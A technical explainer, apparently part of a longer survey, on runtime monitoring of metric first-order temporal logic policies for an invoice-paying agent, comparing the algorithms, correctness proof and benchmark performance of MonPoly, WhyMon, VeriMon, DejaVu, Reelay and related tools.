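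Checking this policy one time-point at a time is still straightforward, because the monitor evaluates φ on the current events and reports a violation if φ is false. MFOTL monitors provide this weaker guarantee. They find every violation after a finite wait, but they don't predict violations that have become unavoidable.

### Parts that are true of infinitely many values

*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes MonPoly, a widely used MFOTL monitor that stores its intermediate results in finite tables. MonPoly searches for violations, so it works with the negation of the policy. It also drops the outer "always" and the universal quantifiers. The basic invoice policy becomes:

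pay(p, a) ∧ ¬◆[0,24] approve(p, a)

At each time-point, MonPoly outputs the values of p and a that make this formula true. At hour 30, it outputs (Acme, 500), so the company can see which payment broke the rule.

The second half, ¬◆[0,24] approve(p, a), would be a problem on its own because infinitely many pairs satisfy it at any moment. It is true of every pair that nobody has approved in the last 24 hours, including (Acme, 501), (Acme, 502) and so on. When it is combined with pay(p, a), the monitor only has to check the pairs in the current payments.

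Databases have the same problem with queries such as "list everyone who is not a customer". A query is domain independent if its answer depends only on the values in the data and in the query itself, and not on which other values exist. No algorithm can always determine whether a query has this property. Database theory therefore uses a stricter test, called safe-range, which looks only at how the formula is written. The test works out which variables each part of the formula restricts to finitely many values:

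| Part of the formula | Variables it restricts |
|---|---|
| pay(p, a) | p and a |
| p = Acme | p |
| a > 1000 | none |
| ¬φ | none |
| φ ∧ ψ | those that φ or ψ restricts |
| φ ∨ ψ | those that both φ and ψ restrict |
| ◆φ or ◇φ | those that φ restricts |
| φ S ψ or φ U ψ | those that ψ restricts |

A formula is safe-range if it restricts all its free variables and if the formula under each quantifier restricts the quantified variable. The formula pay(p, a) ∨ flag(p) is not safe-range, because a flagged payee makes it true for every amount a.

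A monitor keeps a separate table for each temporal part of a formula, so each of these parts, and each formula directly inside one, must also be safe-range. The invoice formula meets this requirement because the table for ◆[0,24] approve(p, a) contains only approved pairs, and the negation is outside that part. MonPoly allows a negated formula with free variables next to another formula in an "and", and also on the left of "since" or "until". The revocation policy has a negated formula on the left of "since".

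### Turning a rejected formula into an accepted one

Suppose that the log repeats the full list of approved suppliers at every time-point, as events listed(p). The company wants a report of each payment to a supplier who was off the list at some time in the last 24 hours:

pay(p, a) ∧ ◆[0,24] ¬listed(p)

The whole formula is true of only finitely many pairs, but ◆[0,24] ¬listed(p) is true of infinitely many names, so its table would be infinite. The 2008 paper by Basin and colleagues gives rules for rewriting such formulas. They copy the restricting part, here pay(p, a), to the place that needs it:

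pay(p, a) ∧ ◆[0,24] (¬listed(p) ∧ ◇[0,24] pay(p, a))

The two formulas are equivalent. If the agent pays p now, at every time-point in the last 24 hours it was true that the agent would pay p within 24 hours. The inner part is now true only of payees the agent actually pays, so every table is finite.

Rewriting the formula delays the 2008 algorithm's verdict by a day, because the original formula referred only to the past and the new one contains "eventually". The method also fails if the "once" has no window, because the rewritten formula would then contain an "eventually" with no deadline.

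A past-only formula for almost the same rule needs no delay:

pay(p, a) ∧ ¬(listed(p) S[24,∞) listed(p))

With this formula, the monitor reports a payment unless the payee has been on the list at every time-point since one that is at least 24 hours old. It therefore reports every payment on the first day of monitoring, when no time-point is old enough.

MonPoly automatically rewrites formulas by replacing abbreviations and moving negations inwards. If the result still fails the test, it tries further rewrite rules. If these fail too, it reports which part of the formula caused the rejection and why. A rejected formula may still be monitorable, because the test depends on how the formula is written, and an equivalent formula may pass.

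A rejection can also expose a mistake in the policy. Basin and colleagues discuss a rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days. The formula publish(r) → ◇[0,6] approve(m, r) effectively requires approval from everybody. Its negation holds for the report paired with each of the infinitely many m who did not approve it, so the monitor rejects the formula. Writing ◇[0,6] ∃m. approve(m, r) removes m from the output and states the intended rule, that at least one manager approves.

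### Storing infinite sets

A monitor can avoid the restriction on data by storing each relation as a finite automaton instead of a table. The 2008 paper does this using automatic structures. The automaton reads a value symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. For a pair, it reads both values side by side and pads the shorter one with a blank symbol.

An automaton with a few states can accept infinitely many pairs. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of a deterministic automaton negates the relation it represents, so the monitor can represent ¬◆[0,24] approve(p, a) as a standalone formula. There are also standard constructions for "and" and ∃. This version of the monitor therefore allows negation and quantifiers anywhere, though future windows must still be finite. It can also handle traces with infinite relations, if an automaton can recognise those relations.

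In their MonPoly paper, Basin and colleagues call the performance overhead of automata "significant", and MonPoly uses only finite tables. The 2008 paper proves a limit on how much memory tables need, under some conditions, but leaves the question open for automata because their size is hard to bound.

*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, 2024) presents WhyMon, a monitor that uses decision trees. Each level of a tree represents a variable, and the branches divide all possible values of that variable into finitely many groups. At hour 10 of the invoice trace, the tree for ¬◆[0,24] approve(p, a) has two branches for p, "Acme" and "any other payee". The "any other payee" branch leads directly to "true". Under "Acme", the amount 500 leads to "false" and any other amount leads to "true".

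One branch for "any other" value is enough as long as the formula doesn't compare two variables, because values that appear in neither the trace nor the formula are then interchangeable. If the formula does compare variables, two payees that don't appear in the trace may be the same or different, and a single branch can't represent both cases. The 2024 version of WhyMon therefore excludes equality between variables, so it can't check the corrected bank rule on suspicious transactions, which requires transaction u to differ from transaction n. Its language also has no sums, so it can't check a spending cap, and it too requires finite future windows.

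Within those limits, WhyMon accepts negation anywhere and returns both the satisfying and the violating values, with an explanation for each. Lima and colleagues compared it with MonPoly on a log of about 5 million time-points from a Nokia data-collection project. The rule required data deleted from one database to disappear from another within a minute. WhyMon took 17 minutes and 51 seconds, and MonPoly took 1 minute and 10 seconds on a slightly altered but equivalent formula.

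The comparison covers one rule and one log, and part of the fifteenfold difference comes from generating explanations, which MonPoly doesn't do. WhyMon still processed more than 4,000 time-points a second, far more than a single agent is likely to generate, although a rule with a window longer than a minute could slow it down.

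## How does a monitor update its answer with each new event?

MonPoly reads each event once and keeps only the facts about the past that can still affect a verdict. For the invoice policy, these facts fit in one small table of approvals. A program that instead checked each payment by searching the log backwards for an approval would have to keep the whole log, and its searches would get slower as the log grew.

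### One table for each part of the formula

In the negated form that MonPoly uses, the invoice policy is:

pay(p, a) ∧ ¬(¬revoke(p, a) S[0,24] approve(p, a))

In their retrospective, Basin and colleagues describe such a formula as a tree. The leaves are the predicates pay, revoke and approve. "Since" connects approve and revoke, and "and not" connects the result to pay at the root. At each time-point, the monitor fills the leaves with the current events. Then, moving from the leaves to the root, it computes a table for each part of the formula, listing the values that make that part true at that time-point. The table at the root is the output.

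Apart from the temporal operators, each step up the tree is a standard database operation:

| Part of the formula | Operation | Rows in the result |
|---|---|---|
| φ ∧ ψ | join | combinations of a row of φ and a row of ψ that agree on their shared variables |
| φ ∧ ¬ψ | anti-join | rows of φ that match no row of ψ |
| φ ∨ ψ | union | rows of φ and rows of ψ |
| φ ∧ a > 1000 | selection | rows of φ in which a is more than 1000 |
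| ∃m. φ | projection | rows of φ without the column for m |
| s ← SUM(a; p) φ | grouping | one row for each payee p, with the total s |

The rule about published reports contains the part ∃m. (manager(m, e) ∧ approve(m, r)). Suppose Alice manages Bob, Carol manages Dan, and Alice approves report 248. The manager table contains (Alice, Bob) and (Carol, Dan), and the approve table contains (Alice, 248). The join matches the tables on the manager's name and produces one row, (Alice, Bob, 248). The projection then removes the manager and leaves (Bob, 248), which means Bob's manager has approved report 248.

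In an anti-join, the negated table may have fewer columns than the other. For example, pay(p, a) ∧ ¬flag(p) removes every payment to a flagged payee, whatever the amount. A formula with no free variables also has a table, which contains one empty row if the formula is true and no rows if it is false.

Equivalent formulas can produce intermediate tables of very different sizes. Suppose one time-point contains ten payments of different amounts to Acme and flags for 20 payees. For ∃a. (pay(p, a) ∧ flag(q)), the monitor first joins the two tables. They share no variable, so the join has 200 rows, and removing the amounts leaves 20 distinct rows. For (∃a. pay(p, a)) ∧ flag(q), the monitor first reduces the ten payments to one row and never produces a table with more than 20 rows. In their MonPoly paper, Basin and colleagues recommend simplifying formulas this way before monitoring starts.

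### The state behind "since"

Temporal operators also need information from earlier time-points. For "previously φ", the monitor only has to save the table for φ and output it at the next time-point if the gap between the two timestamps is in the window.

For "since", the monitor keeps a table of rows that have satisfied the right side, each with the timestamp at which they did so. Here is the procedure for "left S[c,d] right":

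```
T = empty table of (row, time) pairs

for each new time-point with timestamp t:
    remove from T every pair whose row fails the left side now
    add (row, t) to T for every row that satisfies the right side now
    remove from T every pair with t - time > d
    output every row that has a pair in T with t - time >= c
```

The first step removes rows through a join with the table for the left side. If the left side is a negation, as in ¬revoke(p, a), the step instead uses an anti-join with the table for revoke(p, a).

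In the invoice policy, c is 0 and d is 24. The stored table develops as follows, with the approval's timestamp as the last entry in each row:

| Hour | Event | Change to the stored table | Stored table afterwards | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(Acme, 500) | Acme added | (Acme, 500, 0) | none |
| 10 | pay(Acme, 500) | none | (Acme, 500, 0) | none |
| 12 | approve(Birch, 900) | Birch added | (Acme, 500, 0), (Birch, 900, 12) | none |
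| 30 | pay(Acme, 500) | Acme expired | (Birch, 900, 12) | (Acme, 500) |
| 33 | revoke(Birch, 900) | Birch removed | empty | none |
| 35 | pay(Birch, 900) | none | empty | (Birch, 900) |

At hour 10, "since" outputs (Acme, 500). The anti-join at the root removes this row from the current payments, leaving no violation to report. At hours 30 and 35, the payment has no matching row in the output of "since", so the anti-join keeps it and the monitor reports a violation.

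The approval for Acme expires after hour 24 but stays in memory until the event at hour 30. This doesn't affect the monitor's output, because the monitor removes expired rows before producing it.

The order of the first two steps matters. If a manager revokes and re-approves the payment to Birch at the same time-point, the monitor removes the old row and then adds a new one, so the new approval counts, as the definition of "since" requires. If the steps were reversed, the revocation would also remove the new approval.

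The 2008 algorithm by Basin and colleagues stores the age of each match. A new match has age 0, and at each later time-point the monitor increases every age by the time elapsed since the previous time-point. Storing timestamps instead gives the same answers without having to update every match.

A monitor can sometimes leave out rows that could never affect a verdict. If a policy covers only payments above 1,000, the monitor need not store approvals for smaller amounts. The 2008 paper proposes this optimisation, adapted from earlier work on databases.

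### How many timestamps each row needs

A manager may approve the same payment several times. If a second approval of 500 for Acme arrives at hour 8, the monitor can discard the timestamp 0 and keep only 8. The older approval can no longer affect the answer, because each approval counts from the moment it arrives, the newer one expires later, and a revocation would cancel both.

This reasoning fails if the window starts later than zero. The bank in the earlier example requires an authorisation between 2 and 20 days before a large transaction. An employee might authorise a transaction on day 0 and again on day 5, and the transaction might go ahead on day 6. A monitor that had kept only the newer authorisation would report a violation that did not happen, because that authorisation is only a day old. The monitor must therefore keep the older authorisation until day 7, when the newer one is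 2 days old and also falls in the window. It can then discard the older one.

If the window has no upper limit, the monitor needs to keep only the earliest timestamp, because that one reaches the minimum age first and never expires. For example, to check that a payee has been on the supplier list for at least 24 hours, the monitor stores only when the payee's current unbroken period on the list began.

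| Window of "since" | Timestamps to keep for each row |
|---|---|
| [0,∞) | none, since the row alone is enough |
| [0,d] | the latest |
| [c,∞) with c > 0 | the earliest |
| [c,d] with c > 0 | the latest one that is at least c old, and all newer ones |

### Holding events back for future operators

The receipt rule shows how the monitor organises the wait for future events. Its negated form is:

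pay(p, a) ∧ ¬◇[0,48] receipt(p, a)

When a payment arrives, the monitor can fill the table for pay but not the table for ◇[0,48] receipt(p, a). It queues the payment until the second table is ready. The monitor therefore reports on an earlier position in the trace than the one it is reading. A time-point with timestamp t is ready once the monitor reads a timestamp later than t + 48.

Suppose that the invoice agent's trace continues with a receipt for Acme at hour 40, followed by clock events at hours 60, 80 and 90:

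| Hour | Event | Earlier hours now ready | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | receipt(Acme, 500) | none | none |
| 60 | clock | 0, 10 | none |
| 80 | clock | 12, 30 | none |
| 90 | clock | 33, 35, 40 | (Birch, 900), for hour 35 |

The single receipt at hour 40 covers both payments to Acme, because it came within 48 hours of the payments at hours 10 and 30. Nobody sent a receipt for Birch by the deadline at hour 83, so the monitor reports the violation at the next event.

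Waiting times add up when one future operator is inside another. If an approved payment must go out within 48 hours and its receipt must follow within another 24, the monitor may need to wait 72 hours after the approval.

The monitor also has to wait when a past operator contains a future one. The bank rule on suspicious transactions looks back over 30 days, but a transaction counts as suspicious only if the bank reports it within 5 days. The monitor can't finish today's table until it can determine which of today's transactions the bank reports in that time, so the verdict on a transaction is at least 5 days late.

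"Until" needs more state than "eventually", because its left side must hold while the monitor waits for its right side. Schneider, Basin and colleagues describe a monitor called VeriMon, which uses a simplified form of MonPoly's algorithm, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. VeriMon keeps two tables for every time-point that is still awaiting an answer. For example, a rule might say that the agent must not pay a flagged payee until a manager clears the flag, which must happen within 48 hours. One table then lists the payees the agent has paid since that time-point, and the other lists the payees a manager cleared in time and before any such payment.

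Suppose the bank flags Birch at hour 100, the agent pays Birch at hour 110, and a manager clears Birch at hour 120. At hour 110, VeriMon adds Birch to the table of paid payees. Because Birch is in that table, VeriMon doesn't add it to the table of cleared payees at hour 120. At the first event after hour 148, VeriMon reports a violation because Birch is still missing from the table of cleared payees. The payment at hour 110 had already made this violation certain, but VeriMon finishes a time-point only when its window has closed. It also reports time-points in order, so if one is ready early, VeriMon holds back its result until it has reported those before it.

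### Totals over a moving window

A monitor can keep a running total of each user's withdrawals over the last 30 days. After each new event, it adds any new withdrawal and subtracts any that are now more than 30 days old. Adding up all the withdrawals again would repeat almost all of the previous calculation.

The MonPoly paper illustrates its rule against withdrawing more than $10,000 in 30 days with a short log. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. On day 30, Alice's total rises from $6,000 to $12,000, and MonPoly reports her. On day 60, Charlie's first withdrawal is 40 days old, so a monitor that keeps running totals would subtract that $2,000 and add the new $9,000. Charlie never exceeds the limit, although he has withdrawn $11,000 altogether.

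A monitor can update a sum or count by subtracting expired values, but this doesn't work for a maximum. If the largest withdrawal expires, the monitor can't work out the second-largest from the old maximum. The same problem arises when a monitor computes "once" as the union of the tables in the window. An expired table's rows may also be in tables still in the window, so the monitor can't delete them from the union without checking.

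The monitor can save intermediate results and reuse them when the window moves. Suppose the window contains tables 1 to 4, and the monitor has computed their union by first combining 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. When the window moves to tables 3 to 5, the monitor can reuse the union of 3 and 4 and needs only one more operation, to add table 5. This works for any operation whose result doesn't depend on how the inputs are grouped, including sums, maximums and unions. MonPoly uses an algorithm of this kind for "once" and "eventually", and Basin and colleagues state that it performs the smallest possible number of such operations.

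### Decision diagrams instead of tables

DejaVu is a monitor for first-order temporal rules about the past. It represents sets of values as binary decision diagrams (BDDs) instead of tables. A BDD is a graph that tests the bits of a code one at a time and ends in "true" or "false".

DejaVu gives each value a code when the value first appears in the trace. With two-bit codes, Acme might be 00, Birch 01 and Cedar 10, while 11 stands for every payee that has not appeared. To check whether a payee is in the set containing Acme and Cedar, the monitor only has to test whether the second bit is 0. A table always needs one row for each member of a set, but a diagram of a large set can be small if the members' codes follow a pattern. If they don't, the diagram may also be large.

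Negating a set only requires swapping "true" and "false" at the ends of the diagram. The complement of the set above contains Birch and every payee that has not appeared. It is infinite, but its diagram is the same size as the original set's. DejaVu can therefore evaluate negated formulas that MonPoly rejects. The code for unseen values serves the same purpose as the branch for "any other payee" in WhyMon's decision trees.

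Without a time window, the update for the revocation rule takes one line:

valid now = approved now ∪ (valid before ∩ not revoked now)

On the invoice trace, this set contains (Acme, 500) from hour 0 onwards. It gains (Birch, 900) at hour 12 and loses it at hour 33. Like the LTL version of the policy, this version catches the bad payment to Birch but not the one to Acme. Schneider and colleagues tested DejaVu only with past-time formulas without time limits. A later version of DejaVu adds time limits by including elapsed time in the diagrams.

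### Rewriting the formula after each event

A monitor that uses formula progression keeps a formula instead of a table. After each event, it replaces the formula with one that the rest of the trace must satisfy.

Suppose the current requirement is the "eventually" formula ◇[0,d] φ. If φ is true now, the requirement becomes "true" and disappears. Otherwise the monitor waits for the next time-point. If that comes g hours later, the monitor shortens the window by g, and the requirement becomes ◇[0,d−g] φ. If g is greater than d, the requirement becomes "false" instead. "Until" follows the same pattern, except that the requirement also becomes "false" if the left side fails before the right side has held.

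Under the receipt rule, each payment creates its own requirement. Here are those for the payment to Acme at hour 10 and the payment to Birch at hour 35:

| Hour | Requirement for Acme | Requirement for Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | receipt within 48 hours | |
| 12 | receipt within 46 hours | |
| 30 | receipt within 28 hours | |
| 35 | receipt within 23 hours | receipt within 48 hours |
| 40 | true | receipt within 43 hours |
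| 60 | | receipt within 23 hours |
| 80 | | receipt within 3 hours |
| 90 | | false |

Progression settles the requirement for Acme at hour 40, when the receipt arrives, while the table-based algorithm waits until hour 60. Both report the missing receipt for Birch at hour 90. The 2008 algorithm also shortens pending windows this way, but only to work out when it has read enough of the trace to fill a table.

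Progression makes it difficult to keep the formula small, because an "always" at the front adds new requirements at every time-point. The monitor must constantly simplify the formula, for example by deleting parts that have become true and merging duplicates. Progression also suits future operators better than past ones. The invoice policy refers to an approval that has already happened, but a formula about the rest of the trace can't refer back to it, so the monitor would have to store past results separately or convert the policy to future operators.

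Simple rewriting also misses some violations that have become unavoidable. In the earlier example, progression leaves two contradictory requirements after an approval, a 48-hour payment deadline and a 72-hour cooling-off period. Deleting true parts and merging duplicates doesn't reveal the conflict.

### Marking the future instead of storing the past

*Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks* (Ulus, 2026) describes the method behind Reelay, a monitoring library for past-time metric temporal logic. The method uses a sequential network, which has one node for each part of the formula. Each node has a small state, and the network updates every node's state at each step, starting with the smallest parts of the formula.

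For rules without time windows, each node stores either true or false. A node for a timed operator instead stores a set of future times. When an approval arrives at hour k, the node for "approved in the last 24 hours" marks every hour from k to k + 24. To evaluate the formula later, the node checks whether the current hour is marked. It also discards marks for past hours.

"Since" may also have to erase marks. For a window [a,b], the update at time k depends on whether each side holds:

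| Left side | Right side | New set of marks |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | old marks, plus k + a to k + b |
| false | true | only k + a to k + b |
| true | false | old marks |
| false | false | none |

These networks have no variables, so the invoice policy needs one copy for each combination of payee and amount. In the copy for Acme and 500, the approval at hour 0 marks hours 0 to 24. The payment at hour 10 is allowed because that hour is marked, but the payment at hour 30 is a violation. In the copy for Birch and 900, the approval at hour 12 marks hours 12 to 36. The revocation at hour 33 erases the remaining marks, so the payment at hour 35 is a violation. Reelay gets the same verdicts as MonPoly, but somebody has to list the payees and amounts beforehand.

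Marking can save memory because overlapping intervals merge. In the bank example, where the window is 2 to 20 days, suppose an employee authorises a transaction on days 0, 5, 6 and 7. The authorisations mark days 2 to 20, 7 to 25, 8 to 26 and 9 to 27. These merge into a single interval from day 2 to day 27, so the node stores only two numbers. On day 7, the table-based method stores three timestamps for the same history, those for days 5, 6 and 7.

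Ulus also constructs a case in which merging fails. The rule holds if an event happened exactly 600 steps ago, and the event happens every second step. Each event marks one isolated future step, so no marks merge and the set grows to about 300 entries. This case is artificial, but any narrow window that starts long ago causes the same problem if events are frequent and scattered.

The basic version of these networks advances the clock by one unit at each step. If the unit is an hour, the monitor needs a step for every hour, even hours without events. Ulus's second version uses continuous time and treats a period in which nothing changes as one step. However, every period must have some length, so the monitor has to treat an instantaneous approval as lasting a short time.

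Reelay deliberately omits future operators. Ulus argues that a monitor with future operators must either track possible futures, whose number can grow exponentially, or delay its output, and that delayed output is of little use to a program that needs it for an immediate decision. This argument is strong in the case of the approval rule, because the monitor has to answer before the payment goes out. It is weaker for the receipt rule, where some waiting is unavoidable.

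The four designs differ mainly in what they remember:

| Design | What it stores | Values in events | Time windows | Future operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | tables of values with timestamps | yes | yes | yes, with a delay |
| DejaVu | decision diagrams of values | yes | only in a later version | no |
| Formula progression | the remaining requirements | yes, with separate requirements for each set of values | yes | yes |
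| Reelay, as Ulus describes it | sets of marked future times | no | yes | no |

MonPoly's design fits the invoice policy most directly, because the policy needs both variables and a time window. DejaVu's diagrams suit policies with negations that tables can't handle, and Reelay's networks suit policies that track a short, fixed list of things.

### What VeriMon's proof guarantees

Monitoring code is easy to get slightly wrong. Swapping two steps in the procedure for "since" changes some verdicts, and so does keeping the wrong timestamp. These mistakes may affect only rare traces, which ordinary tests can miss.

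Schneider and colleagues wrote VeriMon in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person. They defined the meaning of MFOTL formulas in a few lines, wrote the monitoring algorithm, and proved that its output agrees with that meaning. The definitions and proofs take about 3,000 lines. Isabelle then generated a program that people can run.

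The proof depends on an invariant, a statement about the monitor's memory that stays true after every event. For "since", the invariant specifies exactly which rows the stored table must contain, given the events so far. The proof shows that the invariant holds at the start, that processing an event preserves it, and that the output is correct whenever it holds. It follows that the monitor's output is correct for traces of any length.

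The theorem shows that everything VeriMon reports is correct, so if it reports (Birch, 900) at hour 35, that pair satisfies the negated policy at that hour. It also shows that if the events so far establish that some values satisfy the formula at an earlier time-point, VeriMon will eventually report them. The theorem assumes that the formula belongs to the monitorable fragment and that timestamps never decrease and keep advancing.

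The team also used VeriMon to test two optimised but unverified monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, by running all three on random formulas and traces and comparing the outputs. Schneider and Traytel (2019), in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, report that this revealed several errors in the unverified tools, both of which sometimes departed from the standard meaning of the formulas. MonPoly still had undiscovered errors after years of use.

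VeriMon is slower than MonPoly because it uses simpler data structures. An organisation could use MonPoly for everyday monitoring and run VeriMon on a sample of the same logs to look for differences in their results.

The proof covers only the algorithm. VeriMon uses MonPoly's unverified code to read formulas and logs, and about 130 lines of unverified code connect MonPoly's code to the algorithm. A mistake in any of this unverified code could cause the algorithm to evaluate the wrong formula, even though it does so correctly. For instance, the invoice policy means something different if the parser groups the parts around "since" incorrectly.

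The proof also can't show that the formula expresses what the company wants. If somebody writes the invoice policy with "once" instead of "since", VeriMon correctly reports no violation at hour 35, because that version doesn't check for revocations. VeriMon also correctly reports no violation with the right formula if the log omits the revocation at hour 33.

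## How much memory and time does monitoring need?

An MFOTL monitor uses most of its memory to store tables and most of its time to update and join them. The size of the tables depends on how many temporal parts the formula has, how many variables are in each part, how many distinct values appear in the events, and how many events fall within each time window.

### When memory stops growing

Suppose that the managers of a large company approve 1,000 payments an hour. Under the invoice policy, an approval leaves the table after 24 hours, so the table levels off at about 24,000 rows. If the policy had no time window, an approval would leave only when a manager revoked it. The table below assumes no revocations:

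| Window | Approvals | Rows after a day | Rows after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | all different | about 24,000 | about 24,000 |
| 24 hours | the same 1,000 every hour | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| none | all different | 24,000 | 8.76 million |
| none | the same 1,000 every hour | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a row takes 100 bytes, 24,000 rows take 2.4 MB and 8.76 million rows take 876 MB. Repeated approvals use no extra memory because the monitor keeps only the latest timestamp for each payee and amount.

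A monitor is trace-length independent if its memory use doesn't depend on how many events it has processed. *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring* (Basin, Bhatt and colleagues) lists several such monitors for rules without variables. For past-time LTL, a monitor needs to store only the truth value of each part of the formula at the two latest time-points.

No monitor can achieve this for every rule with variables, because some rules depend on every value that has appeared so far. Under the Chinese Wall rule, for example, a consultant's next access may conflict with any earlier one, so the monitor must store every pair of consultant and company that has appeared. It needs to store each pair only once, so with 500 consultants and 200 companies, the table never has more than 100,000 rows.

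Sometimes an extra window limits memory and rarely changes the verdict. The rule that each approval covers only one payment contains the part ●(¬pay(p, a) S approve(p, a)), which has no window. Unused approvals therefore stay in the table forever, even though another part of the rule rejects any approval older than 24 hours. Changing this "since" to S[0,24] lets the monitor delete them. The verdict changes only in the rare case where the only recent approval is at the same time-point as the payment.

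To check rules with future operators, a monitor must store events until it reaches a verdict on them. If the agents make 1,000 payments an hour and each needs a receipt within 48 hours, MonPoly's queue contains about 48,000 payments, even if most receipts arrive within minutes.

### How variables multiply the rows

If each variable can take n values, a table with k variables can have up to nᵏ rows. Real tables are usually much smaller, but a join can still make them grow quickly.

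Suppose an auditor wants to see, for each payment, which managers approved the payee in the last 24 hours and which employees had requested that payee in the 24 hours before the approval:

pay(p, a) ∧ ◆[0,24] (approve(m, p) ∧ ◆[0,24] request(e, p))

If 50 employees request the same payee and 20 managers then approve it, the monitor has to store 1,000 combinations of manager and employee for that payee. If the formula also included a variable for reviewers, and there were 30 of them, the monitor would have to store 30,000. If the auditor only needs the managers' names, replacing request(e, p) with ∃e. request(e, p) reduces the 1,000 combinations to 20 entries, one per manager.

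The monitor also spends time creating these rows and deleting them when they expire. Adding a variable to a formula can therefore increase memory use and running time much more than adding another simple condition on the same variables.

### Coping with high event rates

The event rate is the number of time-points that share a timestamp. Monitors that queue events for future operators need memory proportional to this rate. Basin, Bhatt and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this growth for MTL, which has no variables.

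Suppose the rule is that a payment to Acme needs a receipt from Acme within 48 hours, and the log rounds timestamps down to the hour. The agents pay Acme 1,000 times between 10:00 and 11:00, and no receipt arrives during that hour. All 1,000 payments have the same deadline, and any later receipt counts for all of them, so they all get the same verdict. The monitor therefore keeps only the first payment in memory. For each of the other 999, it immediately outputs an "equivalence verdict", meaning that the payment's verdict will match the first one's. The monitor outputs "true" for the first payment when a receipt arrives, or "false" if the deadline passes first.

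The monitor has to number the time-points within each hour so that its verdicts can refer to them. Numbering 1,000 time-points takes 10 bits, and numbering a million takes 20. Memory therefore grows with the logarithm of the event rate, which is why the method is only "almost" event-rate independent.

In exchange, the output is weaker. Some verdicts, called equivalence verdicts, only refer to another verdict that is still unknown, and verdicts may come out of order. A program that needs a true or false answer for every payment can work it out from the output, but must store the references itself. A company that only wants to know whether anyone broke the rule can ignore the equivalence verdicts, because the monitor always reports the earliest violation directly as "false".

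Memory still depends on the length of the window. As time passes, a 48-hour window becomes a 47-hour window, then a 46-hour window, and so on, and the monitor tracks all these versions at once. If the log uses seconds instead of hours, the window has 172,800 steps instead of 48.

### Speed on rules without variables

Aerial is a monitor that implements this method. Ulus compared it with MonPoly and Reelay on a six-core 3.8 GHz processor. The traces came from Timescales, which generates test traces for ten common types of timed rule, such as "p does not occur for at least 10 time units after q". Each trace had a million steps and satisfied its rule throughout. Ulus also tested the rule "p since q" on traces in which q occurs very often. None of these rules has variables, so the events carry no data.

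| Rule | Longest time in the window | Aerial (seconds) | MonPoly (seconds) | Reelay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten Timescales rules | 10 | 2.9–5.7 | 5.0–9.5 | 0.30–0.84 |
| ten Timescales rules | 100 | 14.5–31.8 | 4.8–9.6 | 0.23–0.75 |
| ten Timescales rules | 1,000 | 164–363 | 4.8–9.5 | 0.23–0.75 |
| "p since q", frequent q | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.37 |
| "p since q", frequent q | 60 | 22.7 | 6.5 | 0.37 |
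| "p since q", frequent q | 600 | 402 | 36.8 | 0.37 |

Aerial slows down greatly as windows get longer. The running times of MonPoly and Reelay hardly change on the Timescales rules, but MonPoly takes ten times as long on "p since q" when the window grows from 6 to 600.

Ulus explains that MonPoly stores every occurrence of q in the window. It could keep only the one or two newest, as with repeated approvals, so MonPoly's implementation causes the slowdown, not the rule.

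On the rule that Ulus designed to stop Reelay's marks from merging, Reelay took 10.5 seconds, MonPoly took 15.3 and Aerial took 294.

Ulus wrote both Reelay and Timescales, so an independent test is useful. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties*, compared their own monitor, MoniTAal, with MonPoly and Reelay on the same ten types of rule, using traces of about a million events:

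| Tool | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Reelay | 0.3–0.9 | 45–80 |
| MoniTAal | 1.1–4.9 | 4–22 |
| MonPoly | 1.4–6.5 | 4–5 |

Reelay was again the fastest, but it also used the most memory. Grosen and colleagues warn that the tools implement different logics and that Reelay's wordier log format may affect its memory use. Ulus attributes part of Reelay's speed to C++, since MonPoly and Aerial are written in OCaml.

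In both sets of Timescales tests, MonPoly took less than 10 microseconds per event on average. A low average can still include occasional long pauses, which matter if an agent waits for each verdict, so Grosen and colleagues also measured MoniTAal's longest response to a single event. For one rule, it was about 38 microseconds with exact timestamps and about 173 microseconds in the slowest setting, which had uncertain timestamps.

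None of these papers tests a language-model agent, so they provide no tool-call duration to compare with these times. If a call took 100 milliseconds, a 10-microsecond check would add 0.01 per cent. But the benchmarks read stored logs, so their times exclude sending an event from the agent to the monitor and waiting for the reply.

### Tests with data in the events

Fewer tests include data, although the invoice policy depends on it. In Lima and colleagues' test on the Nokia log, MonPoly averaged about 14 microseconds per time-point. The rule had variables for the deleted data, so this figure is closer to what the invoice policy would need than the Timescales results are.

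Sakizloglou, Ghahremani and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History*, compared MonPoly with InTempo, their own graph-query system. InTempo stores a system's state as a graph, records when each element appeared and disappeared, and searches this history for patterns. The test used hospital records of 1,049 sepsis patients over a year and a half, plus two synthetic logs with about 10 and 100 times as many patients over the same period. The rule came from a medical guideline that sepsis patients should receive antibiotics within an hour of triage.

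| Peak memory (MB) | Real log | About 10 times as many patients | About 100 times as many patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| InTempo, keeping everything | 43 | 174 | 1,544 |
| InTempo, with pruning | 29 | 30 | 33 |
| MonPoly | 20 | 31 | 165 |

Pruning removes elements that can no longer affect a result. InTempo uses the time windows in the rule to calculate how long it must keep an element after the element disappears from the system. On the largest log, pruning reduced memory use by a factor of almost 50. It also made InTempo faster than MonPoly on that log; without pruning, InTempo was slower.

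The comparison has limits. MonPoly works with predicates, so Sakizloglou and colleagues had to translate the graph patterns into MFOTL. They used their knowledge of the order of events to simplify the formulas, which helped MonPoly, but they say their translation could probably be better. The results cover only one rule, because MonPoly rejected the direct translation of a second one for its use of negation.

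### Monitoring many policies together

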